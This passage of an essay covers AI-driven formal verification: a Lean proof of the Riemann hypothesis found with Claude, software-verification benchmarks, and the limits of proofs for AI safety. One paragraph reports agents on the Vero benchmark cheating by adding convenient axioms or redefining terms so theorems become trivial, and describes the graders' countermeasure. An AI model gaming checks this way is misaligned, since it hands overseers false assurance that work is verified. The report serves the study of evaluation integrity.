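Progress on ordinary mathematical proofs has been much faster. In 2006, theorem-proving programs were so weak that the engineers in Yudkowsky's chip example had to choose the intermediate lemmas themselves. AI can now both choose the lemmas and prove them.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. It is about 85 times as long as the correctness proof for the seL4 kernel, which took about 20 person-years. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it within a day, before anyone could have read it.

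*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives the reasons for trusting the proof. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as set theory is consistent. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't run during the check.

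Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker took under half an hour to check the whole proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks of all 175,187 files, again without errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

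Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. So mathematicians had very good reason to believe the theorem before anyone could explain the whole argument. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped people could rely on a machine's proof in this way, without having to trust or understand the machine.

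### How well AI can verify software

AI has improved almost as much at proofs about programs. VERINA is a set of 189 small programming tasks with formal specifications. When it was introduced in 2025, the best reported result was 4.9 percent of the proofs at the first attempt. Before the end of that year, a system from the company Harmonic had proved or disproved 183 of the 189. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues settled all 189 in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 without extra training. Many copies of the model worked on different parts of a proof at once, and Lean checked the results.

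Ganguly and colleagues made a harder benchmark, called AEGIS, because the existing ones had become too easy. An AI writes programs in Rust, a language for practical software, and another program translates them into Lean. The proofs have to cover details that mathematicians can ignore. For instance, the sum of two whole numbers may be too large for the space a program uses to hold it, so the AI has to prove that this can't happen.

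*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI agents on whole projects instead of single functions. The 43 projects included cryptographic protocols and distributed systems, with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code and the proofs.

| Benchmark | Task | Best result in the two papers |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Prove or disprove properties of small programs | 189 of 189 |
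| AlgoVeri | The same for well-known algorithms | 77 of 77 |
| NTP4VC | The same for conditions from industrial software | 597 of 600 |
| CLEVER | The same for another set of small programs | 113 of 143 |
| AEGIS | Prove properties of translated Rust programs | 1,054 of 2,000 |
| Vero | Write a whole project and prove every specification | 27 of 43 |

The unsolved AEGIS tasks may include some false statements, and the AI had only 30 minutes for each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best result on Vero, and stronger models have come out since. GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the specifications, but a project counted only if the agent proved all of that project's specifications. The missing proofs often needed long chains of lemmas about how different parts of a project fit together.

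The checker had to be strict because an agent can cheat, for example by adding a convenient axiom or by changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Graders rejected GPT-5.5's answer as cheating on about 14 percent of the specifications it failed to prove. Ye and colleagues guard against cheating by copying only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh version of the project.

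Agents also found legitimate shortcuts. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. The new code met every specification, because none required it to be fast.

### What cheap proofs leave undone

Proofs that are easy to produce make it practical to verify software that changes often, since an AI can redo the proof after each change. They also help people find mistakes in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that two specifications contradicted each other, and corrected several errors this way. But they point out that such proofs can't show whether a specification is complete or means what its writers intended, so people still have to review it.

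A company that wants to prove its AI agent harmless has no agreed statement of what to prove. By contrast, mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, although no one has proved it since Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal version of it. A better theorem prover won't supply a statement of what "harmless" means, although an AI could suggest drafts for people to examine.

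Better provers may not help much with large neural networks. They can find a short proof faster if there is one, but a network's good behaviour may depend on so many small details that every proof is enormously long. Nobody yet knows whether large networks have short safety proofs. Gross and colleagues found mixed evidence. They could shorten the proof, but doing so weakened the guarantee, even for a network that only finds the largest of four numbers.

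Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to convert a network's skills into ordinary code would avoid this problem. For example, Gross and colleagues' networks learned to pick the largest number. Someone who knows that can write a one-line program that does the same, easily prove that it is always right, and use it instead of the network.

In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues automated this conversion for small networks. Their system trained a network on a task, simplified the network, worked out what its internal numbers stood for and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Someone would still have to specify what each program should do and verify that it does so.

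Today's coding agents offer a more direct route than extracting an algorithm from the network. They use what they have learned about programming to write new software, and on Vero they also proved that software correct. This can work for any job that people can specify and a conventional program can do, such as managing a database or controlling a water tank.

It is much less clear how to do the same for recognising a pedestrian or holding a conversation, because these tasks have no precise specification like "the largest of the four numbers" to prove the new program against. If a skill consists mostly of millions of small facts about how things look or how people talk, a program for it might be about as long as the network and no easier to verify.
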